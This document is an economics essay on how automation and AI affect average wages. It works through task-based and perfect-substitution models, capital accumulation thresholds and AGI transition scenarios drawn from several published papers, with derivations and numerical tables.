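Even a routine data revision changes the estimate. An earlier release of the capital series on FRED was in 2017 dollars. If the price of capital goods rose by 10 per cent between the two base years, changing the base year alone would move the estimate by about 0.06, more than its standard error. That standard error includes only the uncertainty about α₁, not the effect of the choice of unit.

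Currencies raise the same issue, so Autor and Kausik convert yen to euros at 0.00744 euros per yen. Leaving Japan's capital in yen would add 4.9 to log k and, at a labour share of 0.6, about 2.9 to the estimated wage gain from a 1 per cent fall in the labour share.

Economists have long known about this feature of production functions. Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, compare A to the gravitational constant, whose value depends on whether physicists use metres or feet. They show that the units of A under Cobb-Douglas depend on the exponents. This is harmless in most applications, where the exponents are fixed. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2011), in *The Choice of CES Production Techniques and Balanced Growth*, consider firms that can choose the share parameter. They find that the efficiency term must vary with that parameter in a particular way to keep the results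 from depending on units.

The approximation behind the regression has a related weakness. Corbo (1976), in *Second-Order Approximations for Estimating Production Functions*, discusses a very similar expansion by the econometrician Jan Kmenta and notes that every parameter except returns to scale depends on the units of measurement. Autor and Kausik assume constant returns, so they do not estimate the one parameter that avoids this problem.

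One common remedy is to divide each quantity by its value in a base year, a method Cantore and Levine trace to F. J. De Jong's work in 1967. The result then depends on the choice of base year instead of the units. The wage now peaks at λ = 1/log(k/k₀), where k₀ is capital per hour in the base year. If capital per hour has tripled since then, the peak is at a labour share of 91 per cent, so a fall from 62 per cent would lower wages. In the base year, log(k/k₀) is zero, so changing the labour share has no effect on output, which amounts to assuming that automation is so-so.

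A decomposition that counts productivity growth in full and then attributes an output gain to the falling labour share probably counts some of the same gain twice. Growth accountants calculate total factor productivity by subtracting the growth of inputs, weighted by their income shares, from the growth of output. If automation raises output by 1 per cent with the same capital and hours, this method records the whole gain as productivity growth. The estimated components add up to within about 1 per cent of US wage growth, but this does not show that the decomposition avoids double counting, because the regression was fitted to the same data.

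There appears to be no published exchange about the units. MIT lists *Resolving the automation paradox* as a working paper dated January 2026.

The task model avoids the problem because c compares the cost of doing the same task in two ways. Suppose $18 of capital can do the work of one hour of labour. An economy with $180 of capital per hour of labour has the equivalent of ten machines per worker, as in the earlier example. Counting capital in thousands of dollars changes the figures to 0.018 and 0.18, but their ratio is still ten, and the wage still peaks at a labour share of 46 per cent. If it takes $180 of capital to replace an hour of labour, the ratio is one and the wage peaks at a labour share of 78 per cent. Knowing only the capital stock and hours worked is not enough to distinguish these cases.

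We don't know how much capital it takes to replace a worker in the next task that firms automate. With a labour share of 62 per cent and $180 of capital per hour, a year's pay for someone working 1,700 hours would cover the rent on about $500,000 of capital for a year. Dividing that by 5.0, the threshold ratio at that labour share, gives about $100,000. Automation would raise the average wage only if the equipment that replaces a full-time worker costs less than this. The true limit is probably lower, because machines wear out faster than buildings and so cost more per year for each dollar invested.

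## How capital accumulation changes the result

With a fixed capital stock and a labour share of 60 per cent, automation raises the wage bill only if machines save at least 81 per cent of the cost of labour. But automation also raises the rental price of capital, because the same machines have more tasks to cover, and this encourages people to build more machines. The extra machines raise output, which raises demand for the work that people still do. The required saving therefore falls as capital grows. If people supply any amount of capital at an unchanged rental price, any automation that firms choose to adopt raises the average wage.

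### The threshold when capital can grow

Under competition the price of output equals the cost of producing it. If that price is 1, and a unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as a unit of labour, the task model gives

I log R + (1−I) log w = 0

where R is the rental price and w the wage per efficiency unit. Differentiating with respect to the automated share of tasks, I, gives

s × d log w/dI + (1−s) × d log R/dI = c

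Workers and the owners of capital share the cost saving, c, in proportions that depend on how much the rental price of capital rises.

To find that rise, take the ratio of capital's income to labour's, RK/(wL) = I/(1−I). With the amount of labour fixed, its derivative is

d log R/dI + d log K/dI − d log w/dI = 1/[s(1−s)]

Now let ε be the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rental price rises by 1 per cent. Replacing d log K with ε × d log R and combining the two equations gives

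d log w/dI = [(1+ε)c − 1/s] / (1+εs)

The denominator is always positive, so the wage rises if c is greater than

c = 1/[s(1+ε)]

With labour fixed, the same threshold applies to the wage bill. When ε is zero, the formula returns the fixed-capital threshold, 1/s.

The table applies the formula at a labour share of 60 per cent. The lower rows give the approximate effect of automating 1 per cent of all tasks with machines that save 30 per cent of the cost of labour.

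| Elasticity of capital supply, ε | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving at the threshold | 81% | 57% | 28% | 14% | none |
| Cost with labour ÷ cost with capital at the threshold | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Capital stock | no change | +1.8% | +3.4% | +4.1% | +4.8% |
| Rental price | +2.9% | +1.8% | +0.8% | +0.4% | no change |
| Output | +0.4% | +1.1% | +1.7% | +2.0% | +2.3% |
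| Wage bill | −1.3% | −0.6% | +0.03% | +0.3% | +0.6% |

The labour share falls by one percentage point in every column. The same machine can lower total pay if the economy adds little capital and raise it if the economy adds a lot.

### When the rental price does not change

If the rental price stays where it was, d log R is zero and the first derivative above reduces to

d log w/dI = c/s

Firms automate a task only when c is positive, so the average wage must rise. Owners of capital earn no more per machine than before, so the whole cost saving goes to workers. So-so automation, with c close to zero, leaves the average wage roughly unchanged instead of lowering it by 1.7 per cent.

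Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same result for many groups of workers. The rise in wages, weighted by each group's share of income, equals the gain in productivity. Their conditions are a fully elastic supply of capital, competition in all markets, and constant returns to scale. Their model has no saving decision. Firms make capital out of final output at a constant cost and use it up within the period. Restrepo points out in his review of the task model that this setup can also represent the steady state of an economy that builds up capital over time and faces a constant interest rate in the long run.

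Keeping the rental price constant can require a very large amount of capital. The next table uses the earlier example of an economy with ten units of capital per worker, starting from an automated share of 0.40.

| Automated share of tasks, I | Wage, fixed capital | Wage, ε = 1 | Wage, fixed rental price | Capital per worker at the fixed rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 10 |
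| 0.50 | 3.16 | 3.70 | 5.08 | 26 |
| 0.60 | 3.12 | 4.52 | 11.4 | 87 |
| 0.70 | 2.77 | 5.25 | 44.3 | 525 |
| 0.80 | 2.08 | 5.44 | 665 | 13,500 |

With a fixed rental price, the wage never falls, but by the last row each worker has 1,350 times as much capital as at the start. With an elasticity of 1, the wage again rises and then falls. It peaks at about 5.5 when machines do 77 per cent of tasks, compared with a peak of 3.2 at 54 per cent when capital is fixed. By the time firms stop automating, it has fallen to 1, the wage without machines.

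*Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) reaches the long-run conclusion without assuming Cobb-Douglas production or modelling tasks. The 2017 discussion paper that preceded it contains a short proof for an economy with one good and one type of worker. Under constant returns, labour receives whatever output remains after firms have paid for capital and materials. A better technology raises output from given inputs. Firms also change how much capital they use, but at the margin an extra unit of capital adds exactly what it costs, so this change doesn't affect what is left for labour. If the interest rate is constant, workers therefore get the entire gain.

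With several goods, capital can become more expensive even at a constant interest rate, because its rental price also depends on the price of investment goods such as machines and buildings. Caselli and Manning show that the average real wage rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In their counterexample, a new technology makes capital much more useful for producing consumer goods but does not improve the production of investment goods. The price of investment goods rises, and the average wage can fall. Caselli and Manning consider a fall in the average wage possible rather than likely, because the relative price of investment goods is falling in most data.

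They also prove that at least one type of worker must gain, even when investment goods become more expensive. If people can move freely between occupations, so that relative wages stay fixed, all workers gain.

When the interest rate rises, the proof for one good becomes

labour × change in the wage = gain in output from the technology − capital × change in the interest rate

Workers lose if the second term on the right is larger than the first. Caselli and Manning call this case hypothetical, because in most standard models the long-run interest rate depends on growth and people's patience, and they see no particular reason why technology would make people less patient.

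### When more capital requires a higher return

One reason for the interest rate to rise is that people may simply not save enough to hold it down. Suppose they save a constant fraction of output whatever the return. In the long run capital then grows in proportion to output, and the task model gives

d log w/dI = (c−1)/s

When capital accumulates, automation raises the average wage only if c is above 1, whatever the labour share. Machines must therefore save more than 63 per cent of the cost of labour. Accumulation helps workers, but most modest improvements still lower the average wage.

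Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, provide a fuller account. In their model households occasionally lose all their wealth, which can stand for a death without bequests, a failed business or an heir who spends everything. They then have to start again from their wages. For households to hold more capital in total, those that keep their wealth must accumulate faster, and they do so only if the return is higher. Without depreciation, the long-run return is

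r = ρ + pθα

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing everything, θ measures people's reluctance to let consumption vary over time, and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α and so raises the return permanently. If p is zero, the return stays at ρ and the average wage must rise, as in the models with unlimited capital. Moll and colleagues prove that, for any given amount of automation, there is a value of p above which the average wage falls.

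Their numerical example uses Cobb-Douglas production over tasks. Capital's share of income rises from 34.5 to 43 per cent between 1980 and 2014, as it did in the United States, and they attribute the whole rise to automation. Labour costs about 30 per cent more than capital in the tasks that machines take over. The return to wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, and output rises by 11 per cent. The average wage is 3 per cent lower in 2020 than it would have been without automation, and 1 per cent lower in the long run.

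The average wage falls only slightly because their assumed cost ratio of 1.30 is almost exactly at the threshold. In their calibration, a return one percentage point higher increases the capital stock by roughly 50 per cent. With a rental price of 11.5 per cent of the value of capital, that corresponds to an ε of just under 6. The threshold formula then gives a cost ratio of 1.25 at the initial labour share and 1.30 at the final one. Capital supply in their model also depends on the wage bill, but the formula still holds because the wage bill does not change at the threshold.

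Moll and colleagues describe their elasticity as conservative, since much of the evidence suggests that capital supply responds less than they assume. Halving it would raise the initial threshold ratio from 1.25 to 1.48. They also find that three measures of the return to US business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, although the return on safe assets fell. That rise is hard to reconcile with an unlimited supply of capital at a fixed return. It doesn't prove that automation raised the return, because the measures include profits from market power, and Moll and colleagues show that higher markups or lower capital taxes would have raised the return to wealth in much the same way.

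In the cases considered so far, more saving always benefits wages, but this may not hold when the choice of technology responds to the amount of capital. In a model by Acemoglu, a larger capital stock can trigger enough additional automation to lower the wage. Rising wages still accompany capital accumulation and technological change in the long run in his growth model, but a higher saving rate lowers the wage at first and later slows its growth.

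### How long adjustment takes

Caselli and Manning compare only steady states, so their results do not show how long workers might have to wait for the gain. If the saving rate is constant, growth theory implies that the capital stock closes roughly a fraction s(δ+g) of the gap to its new path each year, where s is the labour share, δ is the depreciation rate and g is the economy's growth rate. With a labour share of 60 per cent, and the 5 per cent depreciation and 1.5 per cent growth that Moll and colleagues use, this is 3.9 per cent a year, so half the adjustment takes about 18 years. With 10 per cent depreciation, it would take about 10 years.

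A machine that saves 70 per cent of the cost of labour raises the average wage in the long run, but not with a fixed capital stock. Automating 1 per cent of tasks with it lowers the wage by about 0.5 per cent at first. The wage eventually ends up 0.3 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed, but it takes about 22 years to get back to that path, so a worker who was 45 when the machine arrived would probably retire before the average wage recovered.

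These results assume a single round of automation. If new rounds keep arriving before the capital stock has caught up, the average wage can stay below its old path indefinitely, even though each round on its own would eventually have raised it.

### The race between automation and saving

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyse automation that continues until machines can do every task people can, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises steadily. Labour can do any task, but while it is scarce, firms use it only for tasks machines cannot do.

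In Korinek and Suh's model, wages always lie between a lower path, on which the capital stock never grows, and an upper path, on which it adjusts at once to keep the return on capital constant. These paths correspond to the fixed-capital and fixed-rental-price columns in the table above, though tasks in the model are harder to substitute for one another than under Cobb-Douglas. The upper path rises without limit as long as some tasks remain for people, then drops to the lower path at full automation. Once machines can produce everything, including more machines, the return to capital no longer falls as capital accumulates. Saving therefore cannot hold the rental price at its old level, and the argument that workers are guaranteed the gains no longer applies.

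The condition for a collapse in wages is easiest to derive under Cobb-Douglas. When people do only a small fraction of tasks, output is almost proportional to capital and grows at the same rate. The labour share shrinks at the same rate as the remaining human tasks, so

growth of the wage bill = growth of capital − rate at which the remaining human tasks shrink

If the remaining tasks shrink faster than capital grows, the wage falls until it equals the rental price of a machine that can do the same work. Korinek and Suh find the same condition with their lower elasticity. In their notation, capital grows at the long-run rate (A−ρ−δ)/η. Here A is the output of one unit of capital under full automation, ρ is the discount rate, δ is depreciation and η measures people's reluctance to let consumption vary over time.

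The paper's parameter values give capital growth of 18 per cent a year. Wages collapse if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year. If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent, wages grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share tends to zero. The paper gives the limit as one in this range, which must be a slip, because output grows faster than wages under its own growth rates. Below 9 per cent, faster automation raises wage growth, because capital is plentiful and the shortage of tasks it can do holds the economy back.

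Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting from a labour share of about 66 per cent:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Remaining tasks shrink by 1 per cent a year | Grow indefinitely, by about 2 per cent a year |
| Full automation after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
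| A burst of automation, with a long tail of tasks left to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

On their parameter values the wage starts at about 1.40 and falls to 0.50 in a collapse, a drop of 64 per cent.

The recovery in the last scenario depends on capital accumulating very fast. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, so a machine produces half its own value every year once it can do all tasks. If A were 0.2, with the other values unchanged, capital would grow by 3 per cent a year instead of 18. A much slower pace of automation would then be enough to make wages collapse, and any recovery would take far longer.

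Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls Korinek and Suh's work complementary to his own and studies the economy after the race is over. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that AI can eventually do any work with enough of it. All the work that growth depends on then becomes automated. Before that point, output can depend on the product of computing power and labour, as in Cobb-Douglas, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Afterwards, output depends on their sum. The wage settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and more computing power no longer raises it. The labour share tends to zero.

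Restrepo nevertheless concludes that wages will on average be higher than before AGI. This differs from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model largely because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's model has no capital other than computing power, so people in its early economy do most of the work without machines. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which plentiful capital has already made labour scarce and expensive. After the collapse, the wage in their model is 0.50, the same as people would earn in that model with no capital.

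### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Constant returns to scale is one of the three conditions for the long-run result. It fails if production needs something that nobody can make more of, because doubling labour and capital then less than doubles output. Korinek and Suh count land, minerals and sunlight as fixed inputs. Energy is only partly fixed, because people can build more power plants but cannot increase the sunlight or minerals that some of them use. Chips and chip factories are capital because firms can produce more of them, though they may be scarce for years.

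Suppose a fixed input receives a constant fraction m of output, and capital is available without limit at a fixed rental price. As output grows, the owners of the fixed input collect part of the gain through higher rents. Working through the task model again gives a new threshold:

c = m/s

where s is labour's share of all output. If land and minerals receive 10 per cent of output and labour 60 per cent, machines must save at least 15 per cent of the cost of labour to raise the average wage. At a labour share of 30 per cent they must save 28 per cent, and at 10 per cent they must save 63 per cent. Even unlimited capital therefore does not protect wages once automation has gone far enough, because the required saving keeps rising as the labour share falls.

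Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion in their model. If machines eventually take over nearly all tasks, a fixed input makes wages fall to the return on capital within a finite time, even if automation is slow and some tasks always remain for people. When they add a fixed input that receives 10 per cent of output to the slowest of their four scenarios, wages peak after about 10 years instead of growing indefinitely, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25 years.

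Caselli and Manning make the same point about who would benefit, with the example of robots that need a rare earth. New technology still raises the total return to inputs in fixed supply, but labour is no longer the only such input, and the owners of the rare earth could take the gains. The calculations hold the productivity of the fixed input constant. If firms learn to get more output from each hectare or tonne, the wage bill rises in proportion to output, as it does when any input improves under Cobb-Douglas.

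## When machines supply the same task services as people

In the task model, automation can raise the wage because some tasks remain exclusive to people, and higher output increases demand for those tasks. Another family of models keeps the Cobb-Douglas exponents unchanged and adds machines to the labour input, so machines compete with people in every task. If the stock of other capital is fixed, each added machine then lowers the wage, however much it saves firms.

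### Adding machines to the labour input

Let M be the work that machines do, measured in efficiency units of human work. People and machines together supply task services, S = L + M. K now means only equipment: the buildings, vehicles and tools that help whoever is doing the work. Output is

Y = K^α (L+M)^(1−α)

Under competition the wage per efficiency unit is the derivative of output with respect to L:

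w = (1−α) [K/(L+M)]^α

Multiplying by L and dividing by output gives the human labour share:

s = (1−α) L/(L+M)

Task services still receive the fixed fraction 1−α of output, but people receive only part of it. The wage bill is therefore (1−α)Y multiplied by the fraction of task services that people supply. An IMF article (2016) describes robots as capital that in effect adds to the labour supply. They affect the wage in the same way as new workers who bring no equipment.

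If firms add machines equal to 1 per cent of all task services, output rises by (1−α) per cent and the labour share falls by 1 per cent. The wage bill therefore falls by α per cent. The cost saving does not appear in this calculation because people have no separate tasks for which demand could rise.

The table uses α = 1/3, 8 units of equipment and one worker who supplies one efficiency unit.

| | No machines | M = 0.5 | M = 1 | M = 1, equipment doubled |
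|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.00 | 2.62 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| Wage and human wage bill | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Labour share | 66.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Income of the owners of machines and equipment | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 2.67 |

As M rises from 0 to 1, output rises by 59 per cent and the wage falls by 21 per cent. The worker supplies as much work as before, so the whole loss of income comes from the lower wage. If the equipment then doubles, the ratio of equipment to task services returns to its original level, and so does the wage. The labour share stays at one third because it depends only on the mix of people and machines supplying the task services.

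The last column assumes that investors build equipment and no more machines. They may prefer machines.

### The ceiling on the wage

If a firm can rent a machine that does the work of b people, it will not pay a person more than the rental price of the machine divided by b. When firms use both, the wage equals this ceiling:

w = R_M / b

Here R_M is the rental price of one machine. The ceiling isn't necessarily low. While machines are scarce, they rent for as much as the people they could replace are paid, and the wage may hardly move. The wage falls when people can build machines cheaply enough to supply many more of them.

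In the example with M = 1, the machine and the worker each earn 1.06. If new machines become available at half that price, firms keep adding them until the wage has halved too. With α = 1/3 and equipment still at 8 units, halving the wage takes eight times as many task services, so M rises from 1 to 15. Output quadruples to 12.7, and the labour share falls to 4 per cent.

How suddenly workers reach the ceiling depends on whether missing software or expensive computing power had prevented automation. Restrepo considers workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable. If computing power was already plentiful and only the software was missing, their wage drops to the ceiling at once. If the software existed but running it cost too much, firms adopt it only when the wage has risen to the ceiling. The wage then stops rising relative to the price of computing power, but it does not drop.

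The ceiling can also depend on other people's wages, since people build the machines. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI is produced by two kinds of labour, one that AI replaces and one that complements it. The price of AI equals the wage of the workers it replaces. If complementary workers account for half the cost of producing AI, doubling the productivity of AI production quadruples their wage relative to that of the workers AI replaces. As long as firms use both AI and the workers it replaces, this ratio doesn't depend on the supply of either kind of worker.

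### Trammell's argument that wages can stay high

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, wages need not fall to what people could produce with no capital at all, even if robots can do every job. People can still work with vehicles, tools and buildings, and are still productive when they do.

In Trammell's example, investors can use a unit of capital as equipment or turn it into b robots, each of which does the work of one person. If E is the amount of equipment, a unit of capital earns αY/E as equipment and b(1−α)Y/S as robots. Investors shift capital towards the better return until the two are equal, which happens when

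E/S = α / [(1−α)b]

Putting this ratio into the wage equation gives

**w = (1−α)^(1−α) (α/b)^α**

Once robots are in use, the wage does not depend on the total amount of capital, because additional capital is split between equipment and robots in proportions that leave the wage unchanged. The more capital it takes to make a robot, relative to equipment, the smaller b is and the higher the wage, with no upper limit.

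Robots never raise the wage in this example, although the algebra is correct. Investors build robots only if a robot costs less than a worker at current prices. That requires more equipment per worker than the ratio above, which would already put the wage above the level in the formula. If robots are too expensive, nobody builds them, and the wage rises as equipment accumulates, then stops at the level in the formula.

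The next table shows this for one worker, α = 1/3, and total capital of 8 or 80 units.

| Capital needed to make one robot | Wage, 8 units of capital | Wage, 80 units of capital | Labour share, 80 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots impossible | 1.33 | 2.87 | 66.7% |
| 64 | 1.33 | 2.12 | 44.4% |
| 16 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.2% |

In the second row, the optimistic case, the wage ends up 59 per cent higher than it was with 8 units of capital. The whole increase comes from ordinary equipment added before anyone builds a robot. Without robots, the wage would have risen further, to 2.87.

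That case also does not meet Trammell's definition of full automation, which requires machines to produce output from inputs that currently cost less than the human labour involved. At 64 units of capital per robot, a robot initially costs four times as much as a worker. Only the last two rows meet the definition, and the wage falls in both. Better equipment could reverse the fall. Making equipment eight times as productive, without improving robots, would double the wage in every row. But it would also double the wage workers would earn if there were no robots, so the loss caused by robots would remain.

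Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces to Herbert Simon the rule that better technology raises wages if the interest rate stays constant. The rule does not apply to this fall in wages because the return to capital rises. When a robot requires 8 units of capital, the return on each unit rises from 0.083 to 0.132. As under full automation in Korinek and Suh's model, saving cannot bring the return back down.

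The higher return also explains why workers can't carry on as before. Restrepo argues that AGI does not lower average wages because a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and earn what they earned before. In Trammell's example, workers in such a zone would need equipment, and the equipment's owners would now charge 59 per cent more for it. Workers could therefore keep their old income only if they owned their equipment.

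Trammell identifies two further ways for wages to fall. One is that capital may become productive without any task services at all. Suppose a unit of capital can produce A units of output on its own, or can serve as equipment for people. Investors then leave equipment with workers only while it earns at least A, and the wage is

w = (1−α)(α/A)^(α/(1−α))

With α = 1/3, a fourfold rise in A halves the wage. The wage falls because people lose equipment to the fully automated part of the economy, and they need improvements in their own technology to offset this loss.

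A shortage of land or natural resources can also lower wages. Trammell regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation because natural resources receive only a small share of output today. If they receive a constant 5 per cent and machines already do nearly all the work, a tenfold increase in capital lowers the wage by about 11 per cent, and a thousandfold increase lowers it by 29 per cent. The approximation is good for modest growth but gets worse as machines multiply. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett called the conditions for wages to eventually fall below subsistence fairly plausible, while Trammell declined to take a side.

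### Why other versions reach different conclusions

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models machines as perfect substitutes for young, unskilled workers, while the skills of older workers take the place of equipment. Young people save half their wage and divide the savings between machines and their own training. When machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive, the unskilled wage falls from 5.10 to 2.53, and then to 2.03 a generation later. Output nearly triples at first but settles only 25 per cent above its starting level.

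Sachs and Kotlikoff blame the lasting damage on saving: poorer young people invest less, so the next generation inherits an economy with fewer machines and skills. Lower saving does reduce output, but it does not explain the wage. Their economy obeys the same formula as Trammell's, with an extra productivity factor of 10:

w = 10 × 0.6^0.6 × (0.4/u)^0.4

where u is the productivity of a machine. (Their text gives both exponents as 0.5, but the figures in their table match 0.6 and 0.4.) The formula gives 5.10 when u = 1 and 2.03 when u = 10, whatever people save. The second drop, from 2.53 to 2.03, happens because savers respond to the surprise by putting a larger fraction of their money into machines and less into skills.

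Under the paper's remedy, the government takes some of the machines from the old generation that gained the windfall and pays most of the income from them to the young. Total investment becomes almost four times as large as it would be without the policy, yet the wage remains 2.03. Young people are better off because they receive a transfer of about 5.15, more than twice their wage.

Saving matters more in the later paper *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), where more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robot productivity do harm, but large ones help in the long run.

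Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, consider it unrealistic for wage earners to do all the saving. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, and capitalists invest in both robots and equipment. When robots and workers are perfect substitutes, their long-run wage formula is the same as Trammell's, apart from a general productivity term, but they draw the opposite conclusion. When they raise robot productivity by 66 per cent from the point where robots are just worth building, the wage falls permanently by 13.4 per cent, while capitalists' income grows without limit.

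Berg and colleagues find that the wage eventually rises if people and robots are imperfect substitutes. As capital accumulates, people become scarcer relative to robots and equipment, and the return to capital falls back to its old level. In one simulation where robots become three times as productive, the wage is below its starting level for 20 years but ends up 24 per cent above it, and the labour share falls from 61 to 44 per cent.

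That simulation makes equipment harder to substitute for task services than Cobb-Douglas does, which makes an initial fall in the wage more likely. With Cobb-Douglas, the condition for a fall is easy to derive. Let σ_M be the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, and let S now combine the two with that elasticity. For fixed equipment and labour, the wage is proportional to

S^(1/σ_M − α)

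More machines raise S, so the wage falls only if σ_M is above 1/α, which is 3 when α = 1/3. Under perfect substitution, σ_M is infinite. The simulation uses an elasticity of 2.5, at which adding machines would have raised the wage from the start under Cobb-Douglas.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses an elasticity of 2, so AI raises the wage in its model. James Yango defends that choice by pointing out that most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates cover all kinds of capital, including buildings and hand tools, so they are weak evidence about machines designed to do a person's job. Berg and colleagues calculate 2.13 from historical data on information technology and expect a higher figure for newer machines. Direct estimates for AI are scarce, so the evidence does not establish whether its elasticity is above or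 below the threshold.

A very high elasticity of substitution produces different results from perfect substitution only in the distant future. In one version of their model, Berg and colleagues let robots compete for only some kinds of work. When they set the elasticity at 10 and make robots 50 per cent more productive, the wage takes 142 years to recover.

Klaus Prettner's 2019 model uses perfect substitution to study growth and the labour share. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, show that Prettner's analysis mistakenly fails to ensure that machines and equipment earn the same return, which they must because savers can hold either. With equal returns, the wage is again the constant in Trammell's formula, and extra capital lowers the labour share without changing the wage. Heer and Irmen calculate that the corrected model greatly overstates the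 decline in the US labour share over the previous 50 years. This is probably because the labour share in the model falls quickly as capital grows. Once machines are in use, the share is L/(L + bK), where K is all capital, so doubling capital per worker from the point where firms first use machines cuts it from 67 to 50 per cent.

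## When automation reduces paid work but not the wage rate

When machines join people in the labour input, each added machine lowers everyone's wage rate. Bayraktar's model uses the same Cobb-Douglas function but lets firms pay people for less work than production uses. The wage per efficiency unit can then rise while the total wage bill falls. In one scenario, the wage rises by 17 per cent and the wage bill falls by 32 per cent.

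### Task services and paid work

Production again uses task services, S, but firms pay people only for H, the part of S that counts as paid human work. (Bayraktar writes L for what is S here.) Output is

Y = Z K^α S^(1−α)

The wage per efficiency unit is the extra output from one more unit of task services:

w = (1−α) Z K^α S^(−α) = (1−α) Y/S

The wage bill is this price times the paid units, B = wH. Dividing by output gives the labour share:

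**B/Y = (1−α) H/S**

With α = 0.36, the labour share is 64 per cent if firms pay people for every unit of task services, and 51 per cent if they pay for only 80 of every 100 units.

The same formula also applies when machines add to the labour input, where H = L and S = L + M. A low H/S can therefore come from more machine work or from less paid human work. The labour share alone does not distinguish the two, but the wage does, because it depends on S and not on H.

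For small changes, the percentage change in the wage bill is

growth of B = growth of Z + α × growth of K − α × growth of S + growth of H

With capital fixed, the wage bill falls when

**growth of Z − α × growth of S + growth of H < 0**

The first two terms are the change in the wage, and the last is the change in paid work. Output grows by the growth of Z plus (1−α) times the growth of S. Output rises while the wage bill falls if productivity growth is large enough to outweigh any loss of task services but too small to make up for the loss of pay. If S is constant and paid work falls by 10 per cent, any productivity gain between zero and 11 per cent has this result.

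The table starts from 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, with α = 0.36. Capital and productivity stay constant, except in the last row.

| | Start | S falls | S constant | S rises, H falls | S rises, H constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task services, S | 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Paid human work, H | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 103.2 | 106.3 |
| Wage per efficiency unit | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.629 | 0.618 |
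| Wage bill | 64 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 61.8 |
| Labour share | 64% | 60.6% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Productivity gain that would restore the wage bill | – | 9.1% | 11.1% | 13.1% | 3.5% |

When S is constant, machines replace paid work unit for unit, so the wage stays the same and the wage bill falls only because there is less paid work. When S falls, each remaining unit has more capital to work with, so the wage rises and paid work falls by more than the wage bill does. When S rises and H is constant, as when machines are added, the wage bill falls only because the wage falls. When S rises and H falls, the lower wage and the loss of paid work both reduce the wage bill.

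Automation can reduce task services if a new system removes steps from production instead of performing them. The system's contribution then appears in Z, and output falls unless that contribution is large enough.

### The adverse scenario

Bayraktar measures automation with an index, a, which is zero without automation and reaches 0.9 in his calculations. The index is not the fraction of tasks that machines do. Productivity rises with a, and at a = 1 the same inputs would produce about 20 per cent more output than at a = 0.

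People are either low-skilled, with 0.75 efficiency units each, or high-skilled, with 1.25. In the adverse scenario, a low-skilled worker's paid work shrinks in proportion to e^(−3.2a), and their contribution to task services shrinks in proportion to e^(−2.5a). For a high-skilled worker, they grow in proportion to e^(0.35a) and e^(0.55a) respectively. Firms therefore get more task services from both groups than they pay for. Automation also makes more people low-skilled and makes existing capital obsolete faster, so depreciation rises from 6 per cent of the capital stock per period at a = 0 to 18.5 per cent at a = 0.5.

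The values below come from Bayraktar's published results and the functions just described. The population is 1, so the wage bill equals average pay per person.

| Automation index, a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.540 | 2.249 | 2.062 | 1.738 |
| Task services, S | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.674 | 0.550 |
| Paid human work, H | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.581 | 0.450 |
| Output | 1.399 | 1.235 | 1.103 | 0.952 |
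| Wage per efficiency unit | 0.895 | 0.962 | 1.047 | 1.108 |
| Wage bill | 0.895 | 0.726 | 0.608 | 0.498 |
| Labour share | 64% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | 0.671 | 0.324 | 0.159 | 0.075 |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | 1.119 | 1.312 | 1.560 | 1.802 |

As a rises from 0 to 0.5, higher productivity raises the wage by 9 per cent and the drop in task services raises it by 15 per cent. The smaller capital stock lowers it by 7 per cent, so the wage ends up 17 per cent higher. Paid work falls by 42 per cent, so the wage bill falls by 32 per cent. If the capital stock had stayed at its original level, the wage bill would still have fallen by 27 per cent.

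Output also falls by 21 per cent, so the economy becomes poorer as the wage bill shrinks. If firms had paid people for every unit of task services at a = 0.5, the wage bill would still have fallen from 0.895 to 0.706. The gap between S and H accounts for the remaining fall from 0.706 to 0.608, about a third of the total.

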